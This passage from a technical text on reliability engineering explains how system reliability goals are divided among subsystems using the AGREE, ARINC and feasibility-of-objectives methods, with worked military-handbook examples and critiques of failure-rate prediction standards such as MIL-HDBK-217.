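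Regulators have since had to decide whether the figure suits other aircraft. The FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes, *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), set different probability standards for four classes of aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA planned to apply one in a billion to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. The original division by 100 was for a typical large aircraft, but an air taxi may have more or fewer ways of failing catastrophically.

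The Federation notes that manufacturers can now collect large amounts of data from aircraft in operation and use them to re-examine the old assumptions. This should help check the number of failure conditions and the failure rates of individual parts. It will not test the limit directly, because even the 787 fleet, at 3,000 hours per aircraft a year, would take about 300 years to fly a billion hours.

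### AGREE: equal shares for modules

Under equal apportionment, a coder with 20 parts gets the same reliability goal as a transmitter with 2,000. AGREE corrects this by giving equal shares to modules, which are smaller than subsystems.

The advisory group behind the method worked with vacuum-tube equipment, in which each tube came with about 15 other electronic parts. A tube and those parts made one module, so designers counted the tubes to find the number of modules in a piece of equipment. The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-338-1A* calls this way of dividing a system "fictitious", since a module did not have to be a physically separate unit.

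Write n_i for the number of modules in subsystem i, and N for the number in the whole system. If every module gets the same goal, that goal is (R*)^(1/N), by the formula for equal apportionment. A subsystem with n_i modules then gets

(R*)^(n_i/N)

This would be the subsystem's reliability goal if its failure always brought down the system. AGREE accounts for failures that don't with an importance factor, w_i, which is the probability that the system fails if subsystem i does. For instance, a navigation aid that the crew needs only in bad weather might have an importance factor of 0.3.

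The subsystem fails with probability 1 − R_i, so it brings down the system with probability w_i(1 − R_i). The probability that it does not bring down the system is one minus this, and AGREE sets that equal to the share the subsystem has earned through its modules:

1 − w_i(1 − R_i) = (R*)^(n_i/N)

Rearranging gives the exact goal:

R_i = 1 − [1 − (R*)^(n_i/N)] / w_i

Engineers usually want a failure rate, and in the 1950s they wanted a formula they could work out by hand. AGREE assumes a constant failure rate, so that R_i = exp(−λ_i·t_i), where t_i is the time for which subsystem i has to operate during the mission. For small values of x, 1 − exp(−x) is approximately x. Using this on both failure probabilities in the equation gives

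1 − R_i ≈ λ_i·t_i

1 − (R*)^(n_i/N) ≈ (n_i/N)(−ln R*)

and therefore

λ_i = n_i(−ln R*) / (N·w_i·t_i)

The Department prints the same formula upside down, as the minimum acceptable mean time between failures, 1/λ_i.

AGREE allows a subsystem to fail more often if it has more modules, if its failures matter less, or if it operates for less of the mission. Halving the operating time doubles the permitted failures per hour but does not change the reliability goal for the mission. Equal apportionment is the special case in which all subsystems have the same number of modules, run for the whole mission, and always bring down the system when they fail.

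### The 1988 example

The Department's example has four subsystems with 300 modules between them. All four must operate for the full mission of four hours, and the system's goal is 0.90, so −ln R* is 0.1054. For the first subsystem, which has 20 modules and an importance factor of 0.7, the calculation is

λ_1 = (20 × 0.1054) / (300 × 0.7 × 4) = 0.0025 failures per hour

This is one failure in about 398 hours, which gives a reliability of 0.990 over four hours. The table shows the results for all four subsystems. The last column is the probability that the subsystem causes the system to fail, w_i(1 − R_i).

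| Subsystem | Modules | Importance | Mean time between failures (hours) | Reliability goal | Chance of causing system failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.7 | 398 | 0.990 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.5 | 189 | 0.979 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.8 | 45 | 0.915 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.2 | 45 | 0.915 | 0.017 |

Subsystem 3 has four times as many modules as subsystem 4, but its failures are also four times as likely to bring down the system, so both subsystems get the same goal. Their shares of the budget still differ, because the chances in the last column are almost exactly proportional to the number of modules, as they should be under AGREE. Subsystem 3 accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

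Someone who checked the goals by multiplying them together would get

0.990 × 0.979 × 0.915 × 0.915 = 0.81

and might conclude that the allocation had failed. But 0.81 is the probability that nothing at all breaks during the mission. The system can survive some failures, so the right factors to multiply are the probabilities that each subsystem does not bring it down:

0.993 × 0.990 × 0.932 × 0.983 = 0.90

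The gap between 0.81 and 0.90 is the share of missions, nearly one in ten, in which something breaks without stopping the system. Mechanics still have to repair these failures. If the buyer has also set a goal for basic reliability, which counts every failure, AGREE's importance factors do not help meet it.

### The error in the working formula

The working formula is an approximation, and it sets a stricter requirement than the system needs when the importance factor is below 1. It replaces 1 − exp(−x) with x, which overstates a failure probability, and overstates it more when x is larger. When the importance factor is below 1, the probability that the subsystem fails is larger than the probability that it causes the system to fail, so the formula overstates the subsystem's failure probability more. When the importance factor is 1, the two errors are equal and the formula is exact.

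In the 1988 example the error is tiny. It grows when one subsystem contains most of the modules but rarely brings down the system. Take a subsystem with nine-tenths of the modules and an importance factor of 0.2, in a system with a goal of 0.90. Its exact goal is

1 − (1 − 0.90^0.9) / 0.2 = 0.55

whereas the working formula gives

exp(−0.9 × 0.1054 / 0.2) = 0.62

The formula permits about a fifth fewer failures per hour than the exact equation would. This table compares the two in several cases, of which the first two are subsystems 3 and 4 of the Department's example. (Their formula goals come to 0.916 here because the Department rounded 45.6 hours down to 45.)

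| System goal | Share of modules | Importance | Exact goal | Goal from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.916 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.913 | 0.916 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | none | 0.15 |

Raising the system's goal from 0.90 to 0.99 almost removes the error, because all the failure probabilities become small. In the last row, the exact equation gives a negative number because the subsystem is allowed to cause system failure in about 9 percent of missions, but would cause it in only 5 percent even if it broke down every time. The mission therefore doesn't require a reliability goal for this subsystem, though the formula still sets one.

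An error in this direction costs money but doesn't endanger the system. A spreadsheet can now solve the exact equation as easily as the approximate one. Mistakes in the formula's inputs are more serious because they can make the goals too lenient.

### Who sets the importance factor

The Department defines the importance factor as a probability, but its example just gives the four values. In a real project, someone has to work out what would happen after each failure, including which other equipment could take over and when during the mission the crew would need the lost function. Early in a design, much of this relies on judgment.

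The goals are sensitive to that judgment. Under the working formula, halving a subsystem's importance factor doubles the failures it is allowed. If the true importance of subsystem 4 in the 1988 example were 0.6 instead of 0.2, and all four teams met their goals exactly, the system's reliability would be 0.87.

The other teams would also have little reason to notice if the team building subsystem 1 argued its importance factor down from 0.7 to 0.35, because only its own goal would change. If it instead persuaded everyone that it has 40 modules rather than 20, the system's total would rise to 320 and all the other goals would become slightly stricter, so the other teams would be likely to object. The people who know most about a subsystem are usually those building it, but they benefit from a low importance factor, so it would be prudent to have someone else set it.

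The importance factor works well for the navigation aid, because the weather does not depend on how reliable the aid is, but it works badly for two radios that back each other up. The failure of one radio brings down the system only if the other also fails, so each radio's importance factor is the other's failure probability. The designer would have to know each radio's reliability before setting the other's goal.

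Even with both reliabilities known, AGREE double-counts the missions in which both radios fail. If each radio has a reliability of 0.90 and they fail independently, both fail in 1 percent of missions. Each has an importance factor of 0.1, so AGREE gives each a 0.99 probability of not causing the system to fail. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.98, but the pair's reliability is 0.99. It is better to treat the pair as one block, give the block a goal, and then work out the reliability each radio needs.

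Double counting at least makes the targets too strict, while ignoring common causes makes them too lenient. Suppose the radios are like the two channels in the beta-factor example, each failing once in 1,000 missions and sharing a tenth of its failures with the other. The importance factor of each is about one in ten. An engineer who assumed independence would put it at one in 1,000, so the working formula would allow each radio 100 times too many failures.

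### Whether part counts predict failures

AGREE's use of modules rests on the reasonable idea that equipment with more parts fails more often. If one piece of equipment has twice as many parts as another, of the same kinds, the series formula predicts that it will fail about twice as often. Because tubes caused so many of the failures, a designer could quickly estimate how often new equipment would fail by counting the tubes in a preliminary circuit diagram, before the equipment was built or had any failure records.

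The estimate is good only if the modules are alike. A tube that runs hot in a powerful transmitter may burn out much sooner than one in a receiver, but each adds the same amount to its subsystem's allowance. As under equal apportionment, the transmitter team then gets a goal that doesn't reflect how hard its job is. AGREE was also designed for electronic systems, and a count of tubes doesn't measure anything useful about a valve, a bearing or a computer program.

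Transistors and integrated circuits made even electronic modules hard to count. By 1988 the Department recognised that the definition of a module had to expand to include solid-state devices, but it offered no new ratio to replace one tube to 15 parts. What counts as a module greatly affects the allocation. Suppose the designers of subsystem 4 replace its 50 modules with five chips and count each chip as one module. The subsystem's share of the modules drops from one-sixth to about one-fiftieth, and its required mean time between failures rises from about 45 hours to 387. The chips may well be that much more reliable than the circuits they replaced, but they may not be. If the designers instead counted every transistor inside the chips, subsystem 4 would take nearly the whole budget and leave the other three teams with impossible goals.

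Counting parts can also reward the wrong decisions. When a subsystem cannot meet its goal, the Department recommends, among other remedies, simplifying the design and using fewer parts. But under AGREE, a team that simplifies its design before the allocation gets a stricter goal than it would have got with a needlessly complicated one. A spare unit also adds to the module count, although designers include it to make failure less likely. Fixing the counts at the start, based on the functions each subsystem has to perform, would reduce the incentive to add parts.

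All these difficulties arise because the number of modules is only a proxy for how often each subsystem is likely to fail. Where similar equipment has been in service long enough to have a record, engineers can use its failure rates instead, as the ARINC method does.

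## Shares by past failure rates: the ARINC method

Under the ARINC method, a subsystem that causes half of the failures gets half of the failure budget.

### The four steps

In *MIL-HDBK-338B*, the Department of Defense sets out the method in four steps:

1. Convert the system's reliability goal into a maximum failure rate, λ*. The rates allocated to the subsystems must add up to no more than this.
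2. Find each subsystem's present failure rate, λ_i, from past observation or an estimate.
3. Divide each subsystem's rate by the sum of all the rates to get its share.
4. Multiply each share by λ* to get the subsystem's allocated rate, λ_i*.

As one formula:

λ_i* = λ* · λ_i / (λ1 + λ2 + … + λn)

The Department's example has three subsystems with predicted rates of 0.003, 0.001 and 0.004 failures per hour. The goal is again a reliability of 0.90 over 20 hours, which allows the system 0.0053 failures per hour, which the Department rounds to 0.005. The predicted rates add up to 0.008, which would give the system a reliability of only exp(−0.16), or about 0.85.

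| Subsystem | Predicted rate (per hour) | Share | Allocated rate (per hour) | Reliability goal over 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.375 | 0.001875 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.000625 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.500 | 0.0025 | 0.95 |

The rounding makes little difference. A system that only just met the allocated rates would have a reliability of 0.905, and the unrounded budget would give the same three goals to two decimal places.

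### The same percentage cut for every subsystem

Dividing both sides of the formula by λ_i gives

λ_i* / λ_i = λ* / (λ1 + λ2 + … + λn)

The right-hand side is the same for every subsystem. In the example it is 0.005/0.008, or 0.625, so every team must cut its subsystem's failure rate by 37.5 percent. Subsystem 3 has the highest past failure rate, so it gets the largest allowance, four times that of subsystem 2. Its team must also eliminate the most failures, 1.5 per 1,000 hours compared with 0.375 for subsystem 2.

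The main argument for dividing the budget this way is that past failure rates reflect real difficulty. If transmitters have always failed more often than coders, the reason is probably that they are harder to build well. In the earlier radio example, equal apportionment gave the transmitter team a goal of 0.90 when it could reach only 0.85. If the ARINC method starts from what the three teams can achieve, it gives goals of 0.83 for the transmitter, 0.89 for the receiver and 0.989 for the coder, which are all within reach. (They are slightly below what the teams can achieve because the radio as a whole would exceed its goal.)

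The method also removes the incentive to redraw the block diagram. If the designers split the transmitter into two blocks, the failure rates of the new blocks add up to the old rate, so their shares add up to the old share. The other teams' goals don't change, and the designers can split the transmitter before or after the allocation with the same result.

However, the method penalises teams that improve early. Suppose that the team building subsystem 3 had halved its failure rate to 0.002 the year before. The total failure rate would be 0.006, and the team's allowance would be 0.0017 instead of 0.0025. The other two teams would benefit, because they would have to cut their rates by only 17 percent. A team that expects an allocation therefore gets a larger allowance if it waits until afterwards to fix its faults. Managers can reduce this incentive by using the average record of similar equipment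 from several makers, which no single team can change much.

Another objection is that the method ignores how difficult or expensive it is to improve each subsystem. Suppose subsystem 2 is already as good as anyone knows how to make it, while half of subsystem 3's failures come from one connector that costs little to replace. A better connector could cut the system's failure rate by 0.002 per hour, out of the 0.003 required. The ARINC method would still require a 37.5 percent cut from subsystem 2.

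### What the method assumes

The Department assumes that the subsystems are in series, have constant failure rates, and all run for the whole mission. Whether they fail independently matters little, for the same reason as in Breipohl's sum.

To correct the assumption about running time, the designer should multiply each subsystem's failure rate by its operating hours before working out the shares. If subsystem 3 ran for only five of the 20 hours, its expected number of failures per mission would be 0.02, not 0.08. The total for all three subsystems would be 0.10, and the system would meet its goal without any cuts to failure rates.

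The assumption that failure rates are constant is harder to defend. The cloud storage company Backblaze has published daily records of its disk drives since 2013. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) analysed 504,624 of these drives, with 31,881 failures, and found that the failure rate fell early in the drives' lives and rose again as they aged. The paper also cites a study of Google's drives in which the annual failure rate was 1.7 percent in the first year and more than 8.6 percent in the third. A designer who relied on the first-year record would underestimate the third-year rate by a factor of five and give the drives too small a share.

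Even a long record leaves much uncertainty. Amer and Long forecast annual failures for 169 combinations of drive model and year for which they had plenty of data. When their forecasts left out the variation between good and bad years, the ranges meant to contain 95 percent of the annual counts contained only 44 percent. Including that variation raised the figure to 92 percent. They also found that knowing which drive models were installed improved the forecasts much more than choosing between the leading mathematical descriptions of ageing. This favours basing an allocation on several years of records for the exact model rather than on a general figure for disk drives.

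### Where the failure rates come from

Few products have records like these, and a new design has none of its own. For satellites, *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic Parts* (Kosinski, Schow and colleagues, 2024) ranks data from parts operating in orbit first, then life tests on the ground, then rates calculated from a handbook. When trusted data are missing, designers can use experts' ratings, which are the basis of the feasibility-of-objectives method.

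Failure rates in published databases can be very imprecise. *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities* (2026) describes how to combine failure rates for the same component from several databases. One of its entries has a mean of 0.0027 failures per hour, with a 90 percent range from 0.0001 to 0.01. Subsystem 1 in the Department's example has a similar rate, 0.003. If its true rate could lie anywhere in that range, its proper share of the budget could be anywhere from 2 to 67 percent, even with the other two rates known exactly.

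The best-known handbook for electronics is the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), or MIL-HDBK-217F. Its first edition dates from the early 1960s and its last update from 1995. The handbook offers two ways to predict a failure rate.

The parts-count method needs only a list of parts. The engineer looks up a generic failure rate for each type of part, adjusts it for quality, multiplies it by the number of such parts, and adds up the results. This refines AGREE's module count by giving each type of part its own weight. The method suits an early allocation, when designers know roughly which parts they will use but not how much stress each one will be under.

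The parts-stress method comes later, once they know the temperatures and electrical loads. For one common kind of transistor, the formula is

λp = λb · πT · πR · πS · πQ · πE

Here λb is a base rate, and the other factors adjust it for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. With invented values, a base rate of 0.002 failures per million hours and factors of 2, 1.5, 0.5, 2 and 5 give 0.03 failures per million hours. A circuit with 400 such transistors would have a predicted rate of 12 failures per million hours from the transistors alone.

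Analysts obtained the base rates and factors by fitting curves to field failure data, so the predictions are least reliable for new technology. When engineers extended a 1970s formula for memory chips to chips with 16 times the capacity, the predicted mean time between failures was 13 seconds (Peter, Das and Pecht, *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, 2015).

### Predictions compared with results

The ARINC formula uses only the ratios between failure rates. If every predicted rate is ten times too high, the shares are still correct, although the designers will greatly overestimate how far the rates must fall. Errors distort the allocation when they differ from one subsystem to another.

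Predicted failure rates are often wrong. Peter and colleagues collected 14 comparisons of predicted and measured time between failures for aircraft and computer equipment. Twelve of the products lasted longer between failures than predicted, but the ratio of measured to predicted time ranged from 0.54 for an audio selector to 12.2 for a yaw damper, a device that steadies an aircraft's nose from side to side. If a designer divided a failure budget between these two products, the yaw damper would receive 73 percent based on the predicted rates but 11 percent based on the measured ones.

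Some companies have found smaller and more consistent errors. Tandem Computers, which made fault-tolerant machines for banks and stock exchanges, found that its products always lasted 1.5 to 5 times as long as predicted, according to *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* (Pandian, Das and colleagues, 2018). Errors in this range would change the shares much less.

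Military equipment has tended to fail more often than predicted. Jais, Werner and Das (2013), in *Reliability Predictions*, surveyed US defence agencies about systems including communications equipment and missile launchers. The predicted time between failures was 1.2 to 218 times the time achieved in testing or service.

Part of the gap arises because the predictions cover only failures of parts. Peter and colleagues cite two surveys of electronic systems in which parts caused just 22 and 16 percent of failures. The rest came from causes such as design, manufacturing and software. A subsystem with few parts and a lot of complicated software would therefore get too strict a goal.

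For allocation, the most relevant question is whether predictions at least rank equipment in the right order. In 1987 the US Army tested competing versions of a radio from nine vendors. Two of the radios had the same predicted time between failures, 2,000 hours, but one achieved 624 hours and the other 51. The radio that did best, with 6,903 hours, had only the fourth-highest prediction. The predicted order partly matched the observed one, with a rank correlation of about 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. But with only nine radios, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

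These were rival designs for one product, which makes them hard to rank. An aircraft's subsystems may differ a hundredfold in complexity, and a parts count will probably identify the least reliable. The count is much less useful for deciding whether one subsystem should get 20 percent of the budget and another 30.

### The 2015 report and the defence of the handbook

The strongest official criticism came after the Defense Department asked the National Research Council to study why so many weapons were unreliable. Fries, Cherry and colleagues (2015) note in *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* that half of the 52 major systems reported on between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, yet all 52 went into full production.

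In the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), the panel made five objections to MIL-HDBK-217:

- It assumes constant failure rates, which the panel considered false.
- It ignores the causes of failure.
- It deals with components and leaves out design, manufacturing and the connections between parts.
- It represents the environment only through adjustment factors.
- It cannot cover the newest technology, because its formulas need past data.

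The panel was most disturbed by how poorly the handbook ranked proposed systems. It concluded that the handbook and the methods derived from it had "grave deficiencies" and wanted to exclude every version from further use.

Much of this criticism comes from a small group. Das co-wrote the Army survey, the 2015 critique (an appendix to the panel's report) and the 2018 paper on avionics. Pecht co-wrote the last two, sat on the panel, and has long worked on the alternative the panel recommended. Large discrepancies are also more likely to be published than small ones. But the measurements came from several organisations, including Boeing, Tandem and the Army, and the handbook's supporters accept that its absolute figures are poor.

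One of those supporters was Seymour Morris of Rome Laboratory, the Air Force laboratory that received comments on the handbook. Morris wrote in 1990 that the handbook was "not intended to predict field reliability". On this view, a prediction is a consistent way to compare designs. The Department takes a similar position in *MIL-HDBK-338B*, which recommends predictions for choosing between designs but relies on tests to show whether a product meets its requirement. People have used predictions for much more than that. *Revamping MIL-HDBK-217* (Bechtold, 2008) includes spare-parts planning and product guarantees among their uses, and both depend on the actual number of failures.

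Allocation is closer to the use Morris had in mind, because it depends on comparisons. But the Army survey found that predictions could not support comparisons between systems, so this defence is weak on the point most important for the ARINC method.

Other supporters have tried to improve the predictions. Nicholls's *New Reliability Prediction Methodology Incorporates Field and Test Experience* presents 217Plus, a successor that lets engineers combine handbook rates with their own field and test results. Peter and colleagues reply that it still relies on constant failure rates and does not account for failures with a shared cause.

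The panel's preferred alternative is physics of failure, in which engineers work out how a particular mechanism, such as solder cracking from repeated heating and cooling, will eventually break a part. This helps them design the weakness out, but it requires details of materials, dimensions and loads that designers often don't have when they first divide the goal. For an early estimate of a whole system, the National Research Council suggests starting with the reliability of components and subsystems used in earlier systems. This is also the best information for the ARINC method.

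### Prediction standards since the report

The handbook is still used despite the criticism. A standards catalogue lists the US military's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (2022), a notice revalidating the handbook, as current. Kosinski and colleagues say the 1995 version is commonly used to show that a satellite meets its reliability requirement, although people throughout the industry know that it produces incorrect failure rates. They still find it useful for comparing possible designs at an early stage.

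Engineers can choose from several newer sources of failure rates, including 217Plus, the 2022 edition of the French FIDES guide, and the telecommunications industry's SR-332. Kosinski and colleagues compare prediction tools, all of which assume constant failure rates. They recommend using the data that apply most directly to each part, even if one system's figures then come from several sources. This should improve the individual rates, but it can distort the allocation. If one subsystem's rate comes from service records and another's from a pessimistic handbook, the second will get too large a share.

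Present-day predictions also leave out some sources of failure. *FPGA-Based RoCEv2-RDMA Readout Electronics for the CTAO-LST Advanced Camera* (2025) describes a failure-rate calculation for a telescope camera that would be difficult to repair on site. The engineers added up the component failure rates, adjusted for temperature. They excluded the connectors, the bare circuit board and its assembly, partly because board manufacturers don't usually provide failure rates.

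### Smoke extraction in a road tunnel

Past failures can determine the shares even when the size of the budget is still unknown. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) gives an example from a road tunnel, with figures altered for confidentiality, in which the task is to set a goal for the automatic smoke extraction system. Because the system has to work when a fire starts, the goal is a probability of failure on demand (the chance that the system fails when it is needed) rather than a failure rate per hour.

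Jahanian divides the permitted failure probability among four subsystems that must all work: 25 percent to the heat detector, 20 percent to the fire detection panel, 20 percent to the tunnel's control system and 35 percent to the ventilation. Jahanian bases these shares on industry experience and failures observed in similar installations.

Jahanian finds the total by trial and error. The tunnel is expected to have 0.7 fires a year, and its operator will tolerate no more than one catastrophic outcome in 1,000 years. Jahanian starts with a failure probability of 0.1 for smoke extraction and calculates how often fires would lead to each level of harm, which gives about 24 catastrophes in 1,000 years. After a few rounds, a failure probability of 0.004 reduces catastrophes to 0.975 in 1,000 years and also meets the limits for less serious outcomes. This puts the system in the second of four standard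 safety classes, known as safety integrity levels (SILs). The goals for the four subsystems are then 0.001, 0.0008, 0.0008 and 0.0014.

These shares reflect how often each subsystem fails, but not how much harm its failure does. The control system also supports manual smoke extraction and tunnel evacuation, so if it fails during a fire, all three safety functions fail. Its failure probability is 0.0008 and there are 0.7 fires a year, so it accounts for 0.56 of the 0.975 catastrophes per 1,000 years, or 57 percent, although it has only 20 percent of the budget. Reducing its failure probability by a given amount would prevent about ten times as many catastrophes as reducing the heat detector's by the same amount.

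## Shares by expert ratings: the feasibility-of-objectives method

Designers of a new kind of system may have neither failure records for its subsystems nor a parts list from which to predict failures. In the feasibility-of-objectives method, engineers instead rate each subsystem from 1 to 10 on four conditions that make failure more likely, then multiply the four scores. Each subsystem's share of the failure budget is proportional to that product.

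The four conditions are older than the method. Chang, Chang and Liaw (2009), in *Innovative reliability allocation using the maximal entropy ordered weighted averaging method*, credit V. J. Bracha with using them for allocation in 1964. ReliaWiki's *Feasibility of Objectives Allocation* refers readers to the US Army's *AMCP 706-196, Engineering Design Handbook* (1976) for a description of the method. Commercial reliability software also includes the method, as described in ReliaSoft's *Feasibility of Objectives Allocation Model* and PTC's *Allocation Methods*.

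### The four ratings

In *MIL-HDBK-338B*, the Department of Defense defines the ratings as follows:

- Intricacy depends on the probable number of parts and how intricately they fit together. The simplest subsystem gets 1 and a highly intricate one gets 10.
- State of the art measures how undeveloped the technology is. The most developed design gets 1 and the least developed gets 10, which is the reverse of what the name suggests.
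- Performance time is 10 for a subsystem that runs for the whole mission and 1 for the one that runs least.
- Environment is 1 for the mildest conditions and 10 for very severe ones.

The design engineer assigns the ratings from experience, or a group votes on them, for instance with the Delphi technique. In that technique, experts usually answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The raters first estimate what types of parts each subsystem will probably use. If a component has proved unreliable in a particular environment, they raise the environment rating, so past failures can influence the result even when no failure rate is available.

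The rest is arithmetic. Write w_i for the product of subsystem i's four ratings. Its allocated failure rate is

λ_i* = λ* · w_i / (w1 + w2 + … + wn)

This is the ARINC formula with products of ratings in place of past failure rates. Like ARINC, it divides a sum, so independence matters little, and it ignores the cost of improvement.

The 1998 handbook mistakenly gives the range of the products as 1 to 10. Four ratings of 10 multiply to 10,000, or 10^4, so the handbook may have dropped the exponent.

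### Six subsystems and 878 failures

The Department's example is a system with six subsystems and a goal of 0.90 over 120 hours. The failure budget is

λ* = −ln(0.90) / 120 = 0.000878 per hour

or 878 failures per million hours.

| Subsystem | Intricacy | State of the art | Time | Environment | Product | Share | Allocated failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 750 | 0.097 | 85 |
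| Ordnance | 7 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 840 | 0.109 | 96 |
| Guidance | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.324 | 284 |
| Flight control | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2,240 | 0.290 | 255 |
| Structure | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 640 | 0.083 | 73 |
| Auxiliary power | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 750 | 0.097 | 85 |

Guidance is allowed to fail almost four times as often as the structure. Over the 120 hours, the reliability goal is 0.966 for guidance and 0.991 for the structure.

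In the 1988 edition, *MIL-HDBK-338-1A*, the Department told designers to round these rates to two significant figures to avoid implying too much accuracy, but it left the rates for guidance (284) and flight control (255) at three.

### Changing one rating

Suppose the engineers decide that guidance technology is more mature than they thought and lower its state-of-the-art rating from 10 to 7. The product of guidance's ratings falls to 1,750 and the total for all subsystems to 6,970, so guidance's allowance drops from 284 to about 220. Every other subsystem's allowance rises by 11 percent, although the equipment hasn't changed. Flight control's allowance rises from 255 to 282 and becomes the largest.

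A one-point change in a rating affects a subsystem's allowance more when the rating is low. The structure's state-of-the-art rating is 2. If one engineer rated it 1 and another rated it 3, the structure's allowance would be 38 under the first rating and 105 under the second. Lowering guidance's rating from 10 to 9 would reduce its allowance only from 284 to 264. Experts who agree to within a point may therefore still disagree greatly about the goals for mature subsystems.

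The Department doesn't specify how a group should combine differing votes. If half the group rates a subsystem 2 and the other half rates it 8, the ordinary average is 5. The geometric mean, which better suits a method that multiplies ratings, is 4, and using it instead would reduce the subsystem's product by a fifth.

The raters may also have a stake in the result. If the guidance team persuades everyone to raise its rating from 7 to 10, it is allowed 29 percent more failures, while each of the other teams loses about 10 percent of its allowance. The other teams have a reason to object, as they do when a team inflates its module count under AGREE, and they can do so in a group vote. If a single engineer sets all the ratings, they might not be checked by anyone else.

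Redrawing the block diagram can also change the goals, which it could not do under ARINC. Suppose the designers split guidance into two blocks, and the raters give each an intricacy of 8 and leave the other ratings unchanged. Each block's product is then 2,000, and together the blocks get 381 failures per million hours instead of 284. The total would stay at 284 only if the raters gave each block an intricacy of 5, half the original rating, and the Department's instructions don't include that step.

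### Mission hours and operating hours

The rating for performance time seems to contradict AGREE, which allows a subsystem a higher hourly failure rate if it runs for less of the mission. The feasibility-of-objectives method gives such a subsystem a lower time rating, and so allows it a lower failure rate.

The two methods count different hours. The Department multiplies each allocated rate by the full 120-hour mission, so guidance's rate of 284 is in failures per million mission hours, whether or not guidance is running. If its time rating of 5 means it runs for 60 hours, it is allowed 568 failures per million operating hours. A designer who applied the 284 limit to operating hours would be working to a goal twice as strict as the method requires.

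Kim and Zuo, two engineering professors, show that whether to include operating time in the weights depends on what the designer wants. A designer who wants subsystems that operate for longer to have lower failure rates must leave it out. Including it gives all subsystems the same failure rate, however long they operate, if nothing else differs between them.

Even then, the rating is a crude substitute for the number of hours, because the subsystem that runs least gets a 1 whether it runs for one minute or 90 hours.

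### Multiplying ratings

The main theoretical objection is that the ratings only rank subsystems. An engineer who rates one environment 8 and another 4 judges the first harsher, but not necessarily twice as harsh. Chang and colleagues argue that multiplying such numbers is meaningless and misleading. Samanta and Basu also count the measurement scale among the method's fundamental shortcomings.

Relabelling the scale shows the problem. A scale from 0 to 9 puts subsystems in the same order as a scale from 1 to 10, so subtracting 1 from every rating in the Department's example would lose no information about order. Yet the structure's allowance would fall from 73 to 46 and guidance's would rise from 284 to 319. Relabelling can even change which subsystem gets the largest allowance. If the raters kept the environments in the same order but rated the two harshest 9 and 10 instead of 7 and 8, flight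 control would get 297 and guidance 258.

Multiplying the ratings also turns modest differences into very large ones. Chang and colleagues apply the method to a fighter aircraft's radar, which has five units and is allowed 119 failures per 100,000 hours. The transmitter's ratings are 8, 8, 8 and 9, and the filter's are 2, 2, 3 and 2. Corresponding ratings differ by at most a factor of 4.5, but the products, 4,608 and 24, differ by a factor of 192. The method therefore allows the transmitter 51 failures per 100,000 hours and the filter only 0.27, or about one every 376,000 hours. Chang and colleagues doubt that anyone needs such a reliable filter, and expect it to be very expensive.

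Failure rates in real equipment can differ by a factor of 192, and the parts-stress method described earlier also multiplies its factors together. But analysts fitted those factors to field data, so a temperature factor of 2 means that similar parts failed about twice as often. The ratings could be read the same way if the engineers agreed that a subsystem rated 10 for environment should fail twice as often as an otherwise identical one rated 5, but the Department's instructions describe only the two ends of each scale.

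Chang and colleagues also note that 36 different combinations of ratings give a product of 1,280, and they doubt that all 36 deserve the same allowance. This argument is weaker, because a simple device in a harsh place may well fail as often as an intricate one in a mild place.

Multiplying the ratings for intricacy and state of development can also count some of the same difficulty twice, even when the ratings are well calibrated. New designs are often intricate, and engineers may rate an intricate design as less developed partly because it is intricate.

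### A weighted average instead of a product

Chang and colleagues propose replacing the product with a weighted average. They sort each subsystem's four ratings from highest to lowest and give the most weight to the highest. A setting between 0.5 and 1 controls how much more. At 0.5 all four ratings count equally, and at 1 only the highest counts. At 0.9 the weights are about 0.76, 0.18, 0.04 and 0.01, and the radar's data processor, with ratings of 10, 8, 8 and 7, scores

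0.764 × 10 + 0.182 × 8 + 0.043 × 8 + 0.010 × 7 ≈ 9.5

The filter's allowance rises from 0.27 to 9.8 failures per 100,000 hours, and the transmitter's falls from 51 to 31.

These goals are less extreme, but the objection that led to the new method also applies to it. An average also assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge of addition in general. If the raters used a scale from 0 to 9, the filter's allowance would fall from 9.8 to 7.4. The change is smaller than it would be with products, but the result still depends on how the scale is numbered.

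They also say that the data processor should get a larger allowance than the transmitter, and they cite their method's agreement with this as a point in its favour. But the method produces that ranking because it lets the highest rating dominate, so the ranking cannot be evidence that the highest rating should dominate. They asked a reliability engineer and a manager to check the results, and both approved. They did not compare the goals with the radar's failures in service.

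*ME-OWA based DEMATEL reliability apportionment method* (Liaw, Chang and colleagues, 2011) uses a fighter's flight control computer as its example. It multiplies each circuit card's weighted average by the card's predicted failure rate and by a score for how strongly the card influences the others. These additions are informative, but the method again multiplies ratings. It may also count difficulty twice, since a card's intricacy should already affect its predicted failure rate.

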